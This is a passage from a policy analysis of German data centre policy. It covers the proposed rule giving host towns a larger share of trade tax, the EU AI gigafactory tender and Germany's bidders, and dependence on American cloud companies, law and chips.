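For example, a company with €100 million of taxable profit might pay 90 per cent of its wages at its headquarters in Munich and 10 per cent at its only data centre, in a small town. Its base amount would be €3.5 million. Munich's multiplier was 490 per cent in 2025, and the small town's is assumed to be 350 per cent.

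| | Munich | Host town | Company's total tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the base amount, current rule | 90 per cent | 10 per cent | |
| Trade tax, current rule | €15.4 million | €1.2 million | €16.7 million |
| Share of the base amount, new rule | 9 per cent | 91 per cent | |
| Trade tax, new rule | €1.5 million | €11.1 million | €12.7 million |

The host town gains €9.9 million, which raises its revenue about ninefold, while Munich loses €13.9 million. The company keeps the €4 million difference because most of its profit is now taxed at the host town's lower multiplier. If the headquarters town had the lower multiplier, the company would pay more than before.

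If the data centre were in Frankfurt, the city would receive €14.7 million instead of €1.6 million, based on its 2025 multiplier of 460 per cent. Frankfurt could gain revenue as a host but lose revenue as a headquarters city. Cities where operators have offices but no data centres would most clearly lose revenue. Among host towns, those whose data centres have large connections and few staff would gain the most.

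The host town keeps only part of the €11.1 million. Municipalities pass on 35 per cent of their share of the base amount to the federal and state governments, €1.1 million in this case. A richer town also usually pays more to its district and receives less from the state's fiscal equalisation scheme. These two effects vary by state and can offset a large part of the gain.

### How much money would move

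heise online's headline for *Steuer-Coup gegen Bürgerproteste* (2026) announced a reshuffling of billions. The summary of budget effects at the front of the bill gives no separate figure for the data centre rule, so only a rough estimate is possible.

The rule mainly suits colocation operators, which have a little over half of Germany's capacity, or about 1,500 MW. If they earned a taxable profit of 5 per cent a year on construction costs of €14 million per megawatt, their combined profit would be about €1 billion a year. If all of them paid 90 per cent of their wages at headquarters in another town, the rule would move 81 per cent of this profit to the host towns. At an average trade tax multiplier of 400 per cent, this would move about €120 million of tax a year.

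The true figure is probably lower, since many operators have their offices and data centres in the same city. Moving €1 billion of trade tax a year would require companies that only run data centres to make nearly €9 billion in annual taxable profits. The figure of "billions" is plausible only as a total over a decade or more of growth.

The rule would bring no new money to municipalities as a whole. The rest of the bill would cost them €686 million in 2027 and more than €900 million in each of the following four years. The coalition has promised that the federal government will cover part of these losses. Until it does, a town without a data centre stands to lose money under the bill.

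### Reserved power or finished capacity

In its *Referentenentwurf eines EStReformG 2027* (2026), Bitkom supports giving host towns more of the trade tax but objects to basing their share on contracted power. If a developer reserves 1,000 MW for a campus but builds only 250 MW at first and the rest many years later, the town would still be credited with the full 1,000 MW.

Bitkom wants to use the rated IT load instead, which is the maximum load of servers, storage and networks that the finished building can support. EU law already defines this measure, and developers usually state it in their planning documents. It is also close to IT connection capacity, the measure the government uses for its expansion targets.

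A third option is to divide the tax by electricity consumption. The data centre operator Yorizon is lobbying for this in *Zerlegung der Gewerbesteuer gemäß § 33 GewStG* (2026), an entry in the parliamentary lobby register. The company wants the tax office to use a fairness clause in the existing law to apportion 90 per cent of the base amount by each site's consumption.

The choice matters when a company has sites at different stages. In this example, both sites have 250 MW of finished computing capacity. Site A is new and half empty, with power reserved for later buildings, while site B is older and busy.

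| Measure | Site A | Site B | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted power | 1,000 MW | 300 MW | 77 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Rated IT load | 250 MW | 250 MW | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Yearly consumption | 0.5 TWh | 1.5 TWh | 25 per cent | 75 per cent |

The government chose contracted power because anyone can check it in a contract, which helps when two towns may argue over every percentage point. But a town would get a larger share of the tax for power that is merely reserved, at the expense of the town with site B. Contracted power also includes cooling, so an inefficient site would count for slightly more than an efficient one with the same computers. Consumption favours inefficient sites even more, and it changes every year. Bitkom's proposal seems the best of the three, provided the tax office counts only the capacity of finished buildings, not of the whole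 planned campus.

### The word "exclusively"

The Deutscher Landkreistag and the Deutscher Städte- und Gemeindebund, which represent counties and smaller towns, welcome the 10/90 split but consider the restriction to pure data centre companies a serious mistake. Their *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Einkommensteuerreformgesetzes 2027* (2026) describes how the same wording has weakened the rules for wind, solar and storage. A company that also runs a larger canteen at its headquarters can fall outside the special rule. Some companies have added tiny or absurd lines of business to avoid the rule, occasionally in consultation with the headquarters municipality.

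In the example above, a canteen would be worth €13.9 million a year to Munich. The company would lose €4 million by opening one, because Munich's multiplier is higher. A company with its headquarters in a low-tax town would gain from opening one there, and the town would have a reason to help.

For wind, solar and storage, the associations suggest replacing "exclusively" with "almost exclusively". The same change would close the canteen loophole for data centres. It would not cover large companies for which data centres are a side activity, such as a bank with its own server halls or a telecoms company. These companies would still divide the tax by wages across all their offices and shops.

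Cloud providers are harder to classify. The bill's definition of a data centre covers the operation of computer systems and "related activities". A provider could argue that selling cloud services on its own machines is a related activity, while a headquarters city could argue that software and consulting are a separate business. The government does not settle the question in its explanation of the bill, so the courts may have to decide.

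A hyperscaler could put its German data centres into a separate company that only runs them. The host town would then get most of that company's trade tax, but the company's profit might be small. International groups often pay such a subsidiary its costs plus a modest mark-up, and the profits from cloud customers arise elsewhere. If the subsidiary had annual costs of €400 million and a mark-up of 5 per cent, its taxable profit would be €20 million. The small town in the example would receive about €2.2 million a year.

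The new rule would be similarly limited for colocation. The town would get a share of the trade tax on the operator's rental profit, but the rule would not cover the profit that customers make with the computers they keep there.

### Years without profit

A data centre that makes no profit brings no trade tax under any formula unless the company makes a profit elsewhere. New sites often lose money at first because operators pay for the whole building before customers fill it. Companies can also carry these losses forward to offset later profits, but only up to 60 per cent of the part of a year's profit above €1 million.

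Another part of the government's investment policy makes the wait longer. Companies can write off up to 30 per cent of the remaining value of movable equipment each year if they buy it between July 2025 and the end of 2027. This matters most for AI data centres because their chips are expensive.

The 100 MW AI data centre from earlier has hardware that costs €4.1 billion and lasts five years. Suppose the company has no other sites and earns €900 million a year after all costs except this hardware.

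| Year | Profit with even depreciation | Profit with faster depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €80 million | –€330 million |
| 2 | €80 million | €39 million |
| 3 to 5, each | €80 million | €230 million |

The total profit over five years is the same, but with faster depreciation the town receives no trade tax for the first year. In the second year, the company uses part of its loss to reduce its taxable profit to only about €15 million. If it then buys new chips, the next round of depreciation begins.

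Established operators can pay sooner, because the tax office divides the whole company's profit among the towns where it has sites. If an operator with profitable data centres in Frankfurt opens another in Brandenburg, the Brandenburg town shares in the Frankfurt profits from the start, and Frankfurt's share shrinks accordingly.

### Profit shifting within groups

A parent company can also keep profit away from a host town by forming a tax group with its subsidiaries, which trade tax law then treats as sites of the parent. The tax office apportions the combined profit. If the parent is a retailer, the group does more than run data centres and would probably fall outside the new rule. *Nutzung von „Gewerbesteueroasen“ durch Konzerne in Deutschland* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper on companies' use of low-tax municipalities, covers such groups and possible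 countermeasures.

Without a tax group, the data centre company can reduce its taxable profit by paying fees to a sister company. If the company in the main example paid €40 million a year for management and software licences, its taxable profit would fall to €60 million, and the host town's tax revenue would fall from €11.1 million to €6.7 million. The fee has to match what an unrelated company would pay, but tax offices often struggle to find a comparable price for a service that only one group uses.

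At present an operator can save tax by moving its head office and most of its payroll to a town with a very low multiplier. The new formula would close this familiar route by allocating only a tenth of the base amount according to wages.

### What Brandenburg's towns could expect

Brandenburg has several large projects in small municipalities, including the Schwarz Group's construction site in Lübbenau, so the bill attracted attention there. Hausding's *Rechenzentrum in Brandenburg* (2026), published in the regional newspaper Märkische Oderzeitung, covered local reactions under a headline about a coming shower of tax money.

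It is uncertain how much of that money Lübbenau would receive. That depends partly on which company runs the data centre, because the Schwarz Group also runs supermarkets and sells cloud and security services. If a separate company runs only the data centre and stays outside a tax group, the town could receive most of that company's trade tax. If a company with other business runs it, the ordinary wage rule applies. Even in the better case, depreciation on several billion euros of chips could leave little profit to tax in the first years.

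Wustermark has better prospects, because Virtus would not have to write off any computers. Virtus's profit would depend on rents, and its costs would be mostly for buildings, which companies write off slowly. Wustermark would still have to wait for the halls to fill.

### Whether money buys acceptance

The government justifies the new rule as a way to increase local acceptance of data centres. In its explanation of the bill, it concedes that data centres can spoil the landscape, take up land, make noise and need a lot of energy and water, and that host towns often receive none of the tax. It expects councils to provide land more readily if they get a larger share.

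Public opinion is less hostile to data centres than talk of resistance suggests. In a Bitkom poll from September 2026, 66 per cent of respondents were open to a data centre in their own town and 88 per cent said data centres use too much energy, so at least 54 per cent held both views. Many people seem willing to accept a data centre despite concerns about its energy use, which gives councils room to negotiate over its effects.

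But a national poll is a weak guide to how people will react to a particular project, because they answer differently when they know which field the building would occupy and how tall it would be. In a town with 10,000 adults, the third who are not open to a data centre would number 3,400, enough to fill any council meeting. Neither result shows whether tax revenue would change anyone's mind.

Suppose the operator of the disputed €2.5 billion project in Groß-Gerau made a taxable profit of 5 per cent of that investment, or €125 million a year, paid 10 per cent of its wages in the town and faced a multiplier of 400 per cent. The town would receive €1.8 million under the current rule and about €16 million under the new one, before deductions. Sonja Lemke of the Left has complained that data centres bring towns neither jobs nor tax revenue. The new rule would address her complaint about revenue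 but not the one about jobs.

The delay weakens the effect, because councillors vote on the plan four or five years before a large data centre opens, and the first substantial tax payment may come years after that. Many councillors will have left office by then. The operator can't promise a figure, because the town's share depends on future profits, the corporate group's structure and the operator's sites elsewhere. Residents of the nearest streets also have to live with the noise but share the money with the whole town.

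Wind power is the closest precedent. Host towns have had a special share of its trade tax since 2009, and residents still fight many wind farms, though some of these disputes might have been worse without the money. A larger tax share is most likely to persuade a council that is undecided and short of funds. Many councils are in that position now, since German municipalities run a combined deficit of about €30 billion a year. The money will do less to persuade residents who object to the noise or want a binding agreement on water or waste heat.

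The two municipal associations regard the tax rule as only one component. They also want the federal and state governments to examine direct payments like those for wind and solar power, where operators may pay nearby municipalities up to 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a data centre with an average load of 50 MW would pay about €880,000 a year. This is far less than the €11 million in the main example, but the payments would begin when the computers were switched on, and no holding company or canteen could reduce them. The associations also want the government to check whether host towns receive more, which the bill does not provide for.

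## The bid for a European AI gigafactory

In the strategy, the German government promised to support at least one AI gigafactory in Germany. EuroHPC, which selects the sites, was still accepting bids in December 2026, although the government had expected a decision that summer. Several German companies were preparing to compete with one another. Deutsche Telekom's chief executive had said his investors could not finance a gigafactory on the current terms, and a consortium led by the construction company Hochtief had just lost two partners.

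### AI factories and gigafactories

Germany already hosts two of the EU's *AI factories*, which are much smaller than a gigafactory. These public computing centres give researchers, start-ups and other companies computing time and help them use it. The JUPITER AI Factory (JAIF) in Jülich is built around the JUPITER supercomputer, and HammerHAI is based at the High-Performance Computing Center in Stuttgart. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists 19 AI factories in 16 countries, worth €2.6 billion, or an average of about €140 million.

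A gigafactory would be mainly a commercial business. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) puts the cost of one at €4 to €5 billion or more. Each gigafactory must be able to develop, train and run very large AI models and rent out computing power to many customers at once.

EuroHPC measures a gigafactory's size in H100 equivalents. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, is only the unit. Operators are supposed to install the latest chips, so they would need fewer. JUPITER has about 24,000 H100 equivalents. A medium-sized gigafactory needs at least three times as many, and a large one at least four times as many.

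| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Sites planned in the EU | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size in the first phase | 25,000 H100 equivalents | 40,000 H100 equivalents |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 H100 equivalents | 100,000 H100 equivalents |
| Power in the first phase (guideline) | 15–30 MW | 20–50 MW |
| Power after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money for the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
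| Further EU money for the expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

At their minimum sizes, the seven sites together would have 600,000 H100 equivalents, compared with the 1.3 million GPUs that Meta planned to have by the end of 2025.

### Who pays

The private consortium pays for the building, the equipment and the running costs. The EU and the participating states then buy computing time at a price agreed in advance and pay for it over five years. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) calls this "public money as guaranteed demand".

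At a large site, 60 per cent of the computing time the public buyers initially purchase is for platforms on which developers build and train models. The other 40 per cent is for ready-made services, such as access to finished models. At a medium site, the split is even.

EU purchases may not exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match them. To receive the full €1 billion from the EU, a large site would need equipment worth €5.9 billion, which is more than EuroHPC's basic estimate for an entire gigafactory. If a site cost €5 billion to build and three quarters of that went on computing equipment, the EU could buy at most €640 million of computing time. With matching national money, public purchases would come to about €1.3 billion, a quarter of the construction cost.

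The EU may spend up to €5 billion on the programme, but only about €1 billion of that is firm, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. For now, a large site can count on €400 million from the EU and the states combined, or 8 per cent of a €5 billion investment.

If Germany hosts a large site and no other state contributes, the matching rule requires it to buy at least €200 million of computing time in the first phase, and up to €1 billion if the EU pays its maximum. For a medium site, the amounts are half as high. A state that wanted to host a site had to commit its support before the call opened, according to EuroHPC JU's FAQ, although states without an adopted budget could commit provisionally.

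### What Germany wanted and what the rules require

The German government set conditions in its strategy. A private German data centre operator should lead the consortium, and the gigafactory should pay for itself by serving European companies. Researchers, public authorities and the federal security agencies should also be able to use it. At least some of its chips should come from a European designer.

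EuroHPC agrees that the sites should be commercial, but the tender does not guarantee Germany's other wishes. EU owners must control the lead company, but the company doesn't have to be German or run data centres. EuroHPC encourages bidders to consider European chips for the expansion phase but lets them judge whether the chips are good enough. Meanwhile, the European Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to its announcement, republished by CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain. Security agencies could run sensitive work at a gigafactory, but the operator does not have to offer facilities for classified information.

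In March, the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) asked EuroHPC to reject any consortium in which a non-European hyperscaler had a dominant or controlling position. The rule on the lead company partly meets this request. But hyperscalers can still become anchor customers, and the services they run on rented capacity may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. The exemption makes a gigafactory easier to fill, because few other companies could rent tens of thousands of chips at once. Operators must still screen all users, including the hyperscalers' own customers.

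The rules also allow a gigafactory to be spread over several countries, provided one site has at least 75,000 H100 equivalents. Germany could therefore host a smaller site linked to a full-sized one abroad. The EU would divide its purchases among the sites in proportion to their chips, so a German site with a fifth of the chips would receive a fifth of the purchases. It is debatable whether a smaller site would fulfil the promise of "at least one" gigafactory.

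### How the timetable slipped

| Step | Expected in the strategy | Announced in July 2026 | As of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for bids | Early 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Open |
| Deadline for large sites | – | 12 November 2026 | 30 December 2026 |
| Deadline for medium sites | – | 12 November 2026 | 4 February 2027 |
| Decision | Summer 2026 | Early 2027 | Early 2027 |
| Number of sites | At most five | Up to seven | Up to seven |

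The EU adopted the legal basis in January 2026 but did not open the call for tenders until the end of July. By then, 18 member states, including Germany, had signed an agreement to buy computing time jointly with EuroHPC, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. The German government pressed for a German site the day the call opened, according to the news report *Bundesregierung pocht auf Zuschlag für KI-Superrechenzentren* (2026).

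In October, EuroHPC moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids alone is weak evidence of low interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies often submit large bids at the last moment.

On 5 November, EuroHPC gave bidders for medium sites until February. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that some member states needed more time to pass their budgets and commit money. For technical reasons, EuroHPC also discarded every draft and bid already in its system, so companies had to enter them again.

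At the end of November, it also extended the deadline for large sites. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported that the Commission still expected to announce the winners in early 2027. That leaves little time for the medium sites, since independent experts must assess and rank the bids before EuroHPC's governing board decides.

Winners have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to start the first phase. If they sign in mid-2027, their sites must open by the end of 2028. The expansion can take another twelve months once the EU has money for it, in 2028 at the earliest. A German gigafactory could therefore reach full size by 2030, but a late agreement on the next EU budget could delay it beyond that.

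### The German bidders

In 2025, companies and public bodies from 16 countries sent the EU 76 non-binding proposals for AI gigafactories, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. Large German technology companies considered a joint bid. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität* reported in July 2026 that the plan had failed, partly because SAP and Siemens were very hesitant to take part.

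The remaining companies then prepared competing bids. They included Deutsche Telekom, Schwarz Digits, the cloud provider Ionos together with Hochtief, and smaller firms such as Impossible Cloud from Hamburg and Blue Swan from Bavaria. Polarise (2026), an AI cloud provider from Düsseldorf, announced in August that it would bid as part of a consortium.

Separate bids give Germany more chances but divide its potential customers. A joint bid backed by SAP and Siemens could have promised EuroHPC and the banks high demand from the start. EuroHPC ranks bids partly on financial soundness, so several German bids with few committed customers each could all lose to a foreign bid with many.

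Unternehmen-Heute reported on 20 October 2026, citing the newspaper Handelsblatt, that Hochtief was considering several locations for a large site and negotiating with Vodafone. On 3 December it reported, again citing Handelsblatt, that Vodafone and Ionos had left the planned consortium and that it was unclear whether Hochtief would continue with other partners. The companies declined to comment. Losing Ionos would be a particular problem, because the public buyers want finished cloud services and Hochtief is a construction company.

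Deutsche Telekom would prefer to build in Bavaria but had made no investment decision by November. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, said he was disappointed by the tender, according to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft* (2026). He had expected public buyers to use 30 to 35 per cent of the gigafactory, but said they would use at most 10 to 15 per cent under the tender's terms.

A rough calculation supports him. The first phase of a large site has at least 40,000 H100 equivalents, which can supply about 350 million chip-hours a year. The €400 million of firm public money comes to €80 million a year, which would buy 11 per cent of that capacity at an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour, including services. In the earlier example of a fully expanded €5 billion site, public purchases of €1.3 billion over five years would buy about 15 per cent. At €1 per chip-hour, both shares would double, but the operator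 would earn no more from them.

Höttges also said that operators had to reserve 60 per cent of their capacity for public bodies, which would leave many chips idle. That figure is hard to reconcile with public purchases, which normally cover no more than 34 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. However, EuroHPC wants operators to make room for exceptionally large public jobs where possible, which could disrupt sales to other customers.

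His main point still holds, because an operator would have to sell at least 85 per cent of the capacity in these examples to private customers. Höttges said that neither land nor electricity was the limiting factor for a gigafactory, whereas many operators worry most about grid connections.

### What one gigafactory would add

Germany's target requires about 1,500 MW of additional AI and HPC capacity between 2025 and 2030. A large gigafactory with 150 MW would provide 10 per cent of that, and a medium one 8 per cent. If the EU's expansion money came too late and only the first phase was running in 2030, a gigafactory would provide between 1 and 3 per cent. Even if Germany won all seven sites, their combined minimum capacity of 930 MW would be less than the 1,500 MW required.

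The real contribution could be smaller. EuroHPC includes some supporting equipment in its power figures, while the German target covers only the computers. Bidders may also propose less than 150 MW if they can justify it. Because the German target is measured in power, a more efficient gigafactory would contribute less to it for the same computing capacity. EuroHPC expects 20 to 50 MW to be enough for 40,000 H100 equivalents in the first phase of a large site. At that efficiency, 100,000 would need only 50 to 125 MW, or 3 to 8 per cent of the German target.

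The gigafactory could also be larger, since EuroHPC sets no upper limit on size. But if the winner used a site it was already building, the award would add little to existing plans. The Schwarz Group, for example, is already building its data centre in Lübbenau without a gigafactory contract.

### The dispute over demand

The government admits in the strategy that it is unclear how much computing power AI will need. One of its sources is *Built for Purpose?* (2025), a study of the gigafactory plans by the think tank interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. The government cites its warning that the market is moving exceptionally fast and that demand could change greatly in pre-training, post-training and inference.

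In pre-training, a developer builds a model from scratch, using thousands of chips on one task for weeks or months. The chips need very fast links to one another, so a large site has a clear advantage. But few European companies train models on this scale, and when one finishes, the site's operator has to find another customer for the chips.

Post-training adapts a finished model, for example to an engineering company's data. Many more companies could use this, but most jobs need far fewer chips. Inference could bring in thousands of customers, but operators can spread it over many smaller sites.

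Supporters of gigafactories argue that Europe needs its own large-scale computing capacity. When the call opened, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, described access to gigawatt-scale computing as a strategic necessity. Höttges said Germany absolutely needed one or more gigafactories, though Telekom itself did not. A shared site would let companies that can't afford to buy 40,000 chips rent them for a month. It would also spread the cost of power supply, cooling and specialist staff over many users.

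Telekom's AI data centre in Munich is the best evidence of German demand. It sold out within months of opening, and its customers include Siemens and Daimler Truck. Telekom is now doubling the number of chips and raising the power to 20 MW for just under €250 million. If each of the roughly 20,000 chips does the work of two H100s on average, the site will match the first phase of a large gigafactory. Telekom says it could easily fill six or seven more floors.

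The Munich site also shows why companies hesitate to build a much larger one. Telekom can add chips in Munich as customers sign up, whereas the winning bidder for a large site has to commit to 100,000 H100 equivalents before it knows who will use them. Ferri Abolhassan, the Telekom board member in charge of the Munich site, said that money, land and even electricity were available, but that everyone offering them asked whether he could find enough customers. Siemens, for example, rents computing power in Munich but was reluctant to help build a gigafactory.

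Unused capacity in a gigafactory would be expensive. In the €5 billion example, the computing equipment costs €3.75 billion. If it lasts five years, it loses €750 million in value each year, so each tenth of the capacity left idle wastes €75 million a year.

The government's analysis does not settle whether one large site is better than several smaller ones. In the same chapter of the strategy, the government writes that industrial AI needs more inference capacity and that some uses need computing power spread widely across the country. The EU's two-phase approach reduces the risk, because public buyers can see how well the first phase sells before they pay for the second, but bidders must submit a binding plan for the full size from the start.

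### Rival bids from Spain and Finland

Hochtief's Spanish parent company, ACS, was planning its own bid in October with the telecoms company Telefónica and the bank Santander. The two bids had to be completely independent. Both aimed for a large site, so the same limits on public money would apply. Telefónica could bring in customers for the Spanish bid and Santander understands large loans, while Hochtief has since lost the partners that could have supplied customers and cloud services.

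Spain also has cheaper electricity. Its wholesale price averaged about 6.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, compared with 7.9 cents in Germany. Before grid fees and taxes, a gigafactory with an average load of 100 MW would save about €14 million a year by being in Spain rather than Germany. It would save €29 million in Finland, where the price was about 4.6 cents.

In 2025, Nokia was leading a Finnish plan to expand the site of the LUMI supercomputer into a gigafactory. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had hinted that countries with AI factories might get priority, Digital Watch reported. That would help Finland, but also Germany, which has two AI factories.

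The Finnish saving equals only 4 per cent of the value that the computing equipment in the €5 billion example loses each year. A bid that starts with large customers under contract would therefore have a bigger advantage than one with cheap power.

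## Dependence on American cloud companies and chips

When Karsten Wildberger presented the data centre strategy, he said that "Every new data center in Germany strengthens our digital sovereignty", the Hürriyet Daily News reported. The strategy itself is more cautious, describing a strong dependence on hyperscalers from outside Europe and an almost complete dependence on foreign AI chips. The German government fears that unfriendly actors could use control over critical networks, computers or payment systems to put economic pressure on Germany. The EU law meant to help was not in force by December 2026. Two ministries signed a declaration of cooperation with Nvidia in October 2026.

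### Four layers of dependence

A data centre can depend on other countries through the owner of the building, the cloud provider, the laws that provider must obey, and the makers of the chips. For example, a German colocation operator might own a hall in Frankfurt and rent all of it to an American hyperscaler whose customers include a car parts maker in Stuttgart.

| Layer | In the example | Risk for the car parts maker |
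|---|---|---|
| Building | German owner | Small, because German courts and authorities can act |
| Cloud service | American hyperscaler | It can raise prices or close the account |
| Law | German, EU and American | An American court can order the hyperscaler to hand over data |
| Chips | Designed in the United States, mostly made in Taiwan | Washington can restrict the export of new models |

A data centre counts fully towards the government's capacity targets even if only the building is German-owned. Harald Wehnes, a computer scientist at the University of Würzburg, praised the strategy when it came out but noted that a Google or Amazon data centre in Frankfurt remains subject to American law.

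Deutsche Telekom's AI data centre in Munich depends much less on American companies. Deutsche Telekom provides the physical infrastructure, and the German software company SAP adds its business platform and applications for public institutions (Deutsche Telekom, 2025). The chips and some of the software still come from Nvidia.

A conflict with the United States could disrupt cloud services much faster than it would affect the supply of computing power from chips already in use. A customer's systems would stop the same day if a hyperscaler closed its account, while installed chips would keep working for years after a US ban on chip exports to Germany.

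### Market shares

The market research firm Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 70 per cent of the European market for cloud infrastructure. European providers had 15 per cent, down from 29 per cent in 2017. The largest of them, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had about 2 per cent each.

Cloud services used 1,450 MW of German data centre capacity in 2025. If that capacity were split in the same way as European cloud revenue, the three American companies would account for about 1,000 MW and European providers for about 220 MW. These estimates are rough because Synergy measures revenue rather than capacity, and the German figure may include clouds that companies run for themselves.

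Borderstep expects German cloud capacity to reach 2,670 MW in 2030. If European providers doubled their capacity by then, in line with the government's overall target, they would have about 440 MW, or 16 per cent of the total, so their share would hardly change. To reach 30 per cent, they would need 800 MW, almost four times as much as today.

*Germany Seeks Doubling of AI Data Centers by 2030* (Rinke and Burger, 2026) cites Bitkom's finding that non-German providers ran much of the 530 MW of AI capacity in operation at the end of 2025, but gives no percentage. Borderstep has no data on the hyperscalers' AI systems in Germany. The best-known German sites are the JUPITER supercomputer, which draws up to about 17 MW, and Telekom's Munich site, which is growing to 20 MW. Together they amount to less than 6 per cent of the 670 MW that Borderstep counted in 2026.

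Customers can't easily leave a hyperscaler. A company that has built its software around one provider's databases and security tools has to rewrite parts of it to move. The EU's Data Act is due to ban charges for switching cloud providers from 12 January 2027, but rewriting the software costs more than these charges. Moving a petabyte of data at 5 cents per gigabyte costs €50,000, while twenty programmers who spend a year adapting the software cost about €2 million. The government also concedes that European providers cannot yet fully match the hyperscalers' size and range of services.

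### How American law can apply to data in Germany

In 2013 American investigators demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and an appeals court sided with it in 2016. Congress settled the question in March 2018 with the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. A provider under American jurisdiction must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the servers are.

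To read the content of emails or files under the act, investigators normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause that the data contain evidence of a crime. They serve the warrant on the provider, not the customer, and a court can forbid the provider to tell the customer. The provider can object that foreign law prohibits disclosure, but the act sets out a procedure for this only where the other country has an agreement with the United States, as the United Kingdom and Australia do. The EU has no such agreement, so a provider with data in Frankfurt has to rely on the court's general willingness to weigh other states' interests.

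Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court order alone is not enough to justify transferring personal data. A provider can therefore face an American order to disclose data that EU law bars it from disclosing. In 2008 Congress separately allowed intelligence agencies to require American providers to help monitor foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person.

Such disclosures seem to be rare for business customers. Amazon reported that between 2020 and 2025 it gave the American government no content that companies or public bodies had stored outside the United States. But in June 2025 a Microsoft manager told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never pass on French citizens' data without the French authorities' consent. He added that this had not happened so far.

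European ownership does not fully solve the problem, because the CLOUD Act can also apply to foreign companies that do enough business in the United States. The Schwarz Group runs Lidl supermarkets there, and Deutsche Telekom is the majority owner of T-Mobile US. An order against a supermarket subsidiary would achieve little because the subsidiary has no access to German cloud customers' data. An American court might try to reach the parent company, but it would have far less leverage over that company than over Amazon or Microsoft.

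For many customers, losing a cloud service would be worse than having their data disclosed. The United States can impose sanctions without a warrant, and the location of the servers does not protect customers from them. In 2025, after the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped its services to the court as a whole.

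### What "sovereign cloud" offers change

American providers have responded with offers that they call sovereign. These differ a great deal.

| Offer | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| European settings in an ordinary American cloud | Data stay in the EU, and customers can hold their own encryption keys | An American company runs the service |
| A separate European cloud with an American owner, such as Amazon's in Brandenburg | A German company with staff in the EU runs it, and Amazon designed it to work even when cut off from the rest of its network | The parent company owns it and develops the software |
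| American software run by a European company, such as Microsoft's by the SAP subsidiary Delos | The European company controls the machines and the data | Updates come from the United States |
| A European provider's own cloud, such as Stackit from the Schwarz Group | Owner and operator are European | The chips, and often some of the software, are foreign |

Encryption helps most with stored data. If the customer alone has the key, the provider can hand over only unreadable files. But the computer has to decrypt the data to search a database or train an AI model. Some processors keep data encrypted in memory while they work, which makes access much harder for the cloud company. The customer then has to trust the processor's manufacturer, usually another American company.

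Amazon's European cloud is the hardest to judge. If an American court ordered the parent company to obtain data stored in Brandenburg, the German subsidiary's managers would have to refuse or risk breaking European law. Amazon also says its technology prevents its staff from reading customers' data. These safeguards are an obstacle to disclosure, but nobody knows how they would hold up in a serious conflict, because the parent company can replace the managers and change the software.

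Delos's model gives customers better protection against a court order because Microsoft does not hold their data, but it relies on Microsoft for updates. If the US government banned Microsoft from supplying them, Delos could keep its existing version running for a while, but newly discovered security holes would stay open. Delos may therefore suit customers who mainly fear disclosure of their data, but those who fear sanctions need software that someone in Europe can maintain.

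### Chips

According to Bergt (2026) in *Was Nvidia so wichtig macht*, AI chatbots would be unthinkable in their present form without Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has said that Germany is deploying tens of thousands of its GPUs. The government writes in its strategy that existing and planned AI data centres in Germany rely on hardware from outside Europe, and that European chips can hardly compete with "quasi-monopolies". Europe lacks competitive processor cores and memory, in both design and production.

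Nvidia also benefits from CUDA, the software programmers use to run code on its chips. Developers have built AI tools around it since 2007. A data centre that switched to another make would have to adapt and test these tools, and the new chips would have to be cheap enough to make up for the work.

Operators depend on chip suppliers again each time they replace their hardware. If Germany reaches its target of 2,000 MW for AI and HPC and the hardware lasts five years, operators will have to replace 400 MW a year to maintain that capacity. At €41 million per megawatt, the hardware cost estimated for Lübbenau, they would spend about €16 billion a year, much of it on chips designed in the United States.

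The US government has already shown how it could use this position. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule limiting exports of AI chips to most countries. Germany was one of 18 exempt partners, but several EU members, including Poland, were not exempt. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

Europe also has some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply their mirrors and lasers. Banning sales of the machines would be risky, since it would also reduce Europe's supply of chips. New factories won't remove the dependence soon. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is building a plant in Dresden with three European partners, but it will make car and industrial chips, whose technology is several generations behind that of AI processors.

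### Does every new data centre strengthen sovereignty?

Wildberger's claim is most convincing when the alternative is a data centre abroad. If there is no room in Frankfurt, German companies' data may go to Ireland or Virginia. German courts, police and data protection authorities can reach a server in Germany. Building a data centre there also gives work to German suppliers of cooling and power equipment, who can also sell to European cloud companies. The building will probably outlast several generations of computers, so its owner can later rent it to a European provider.

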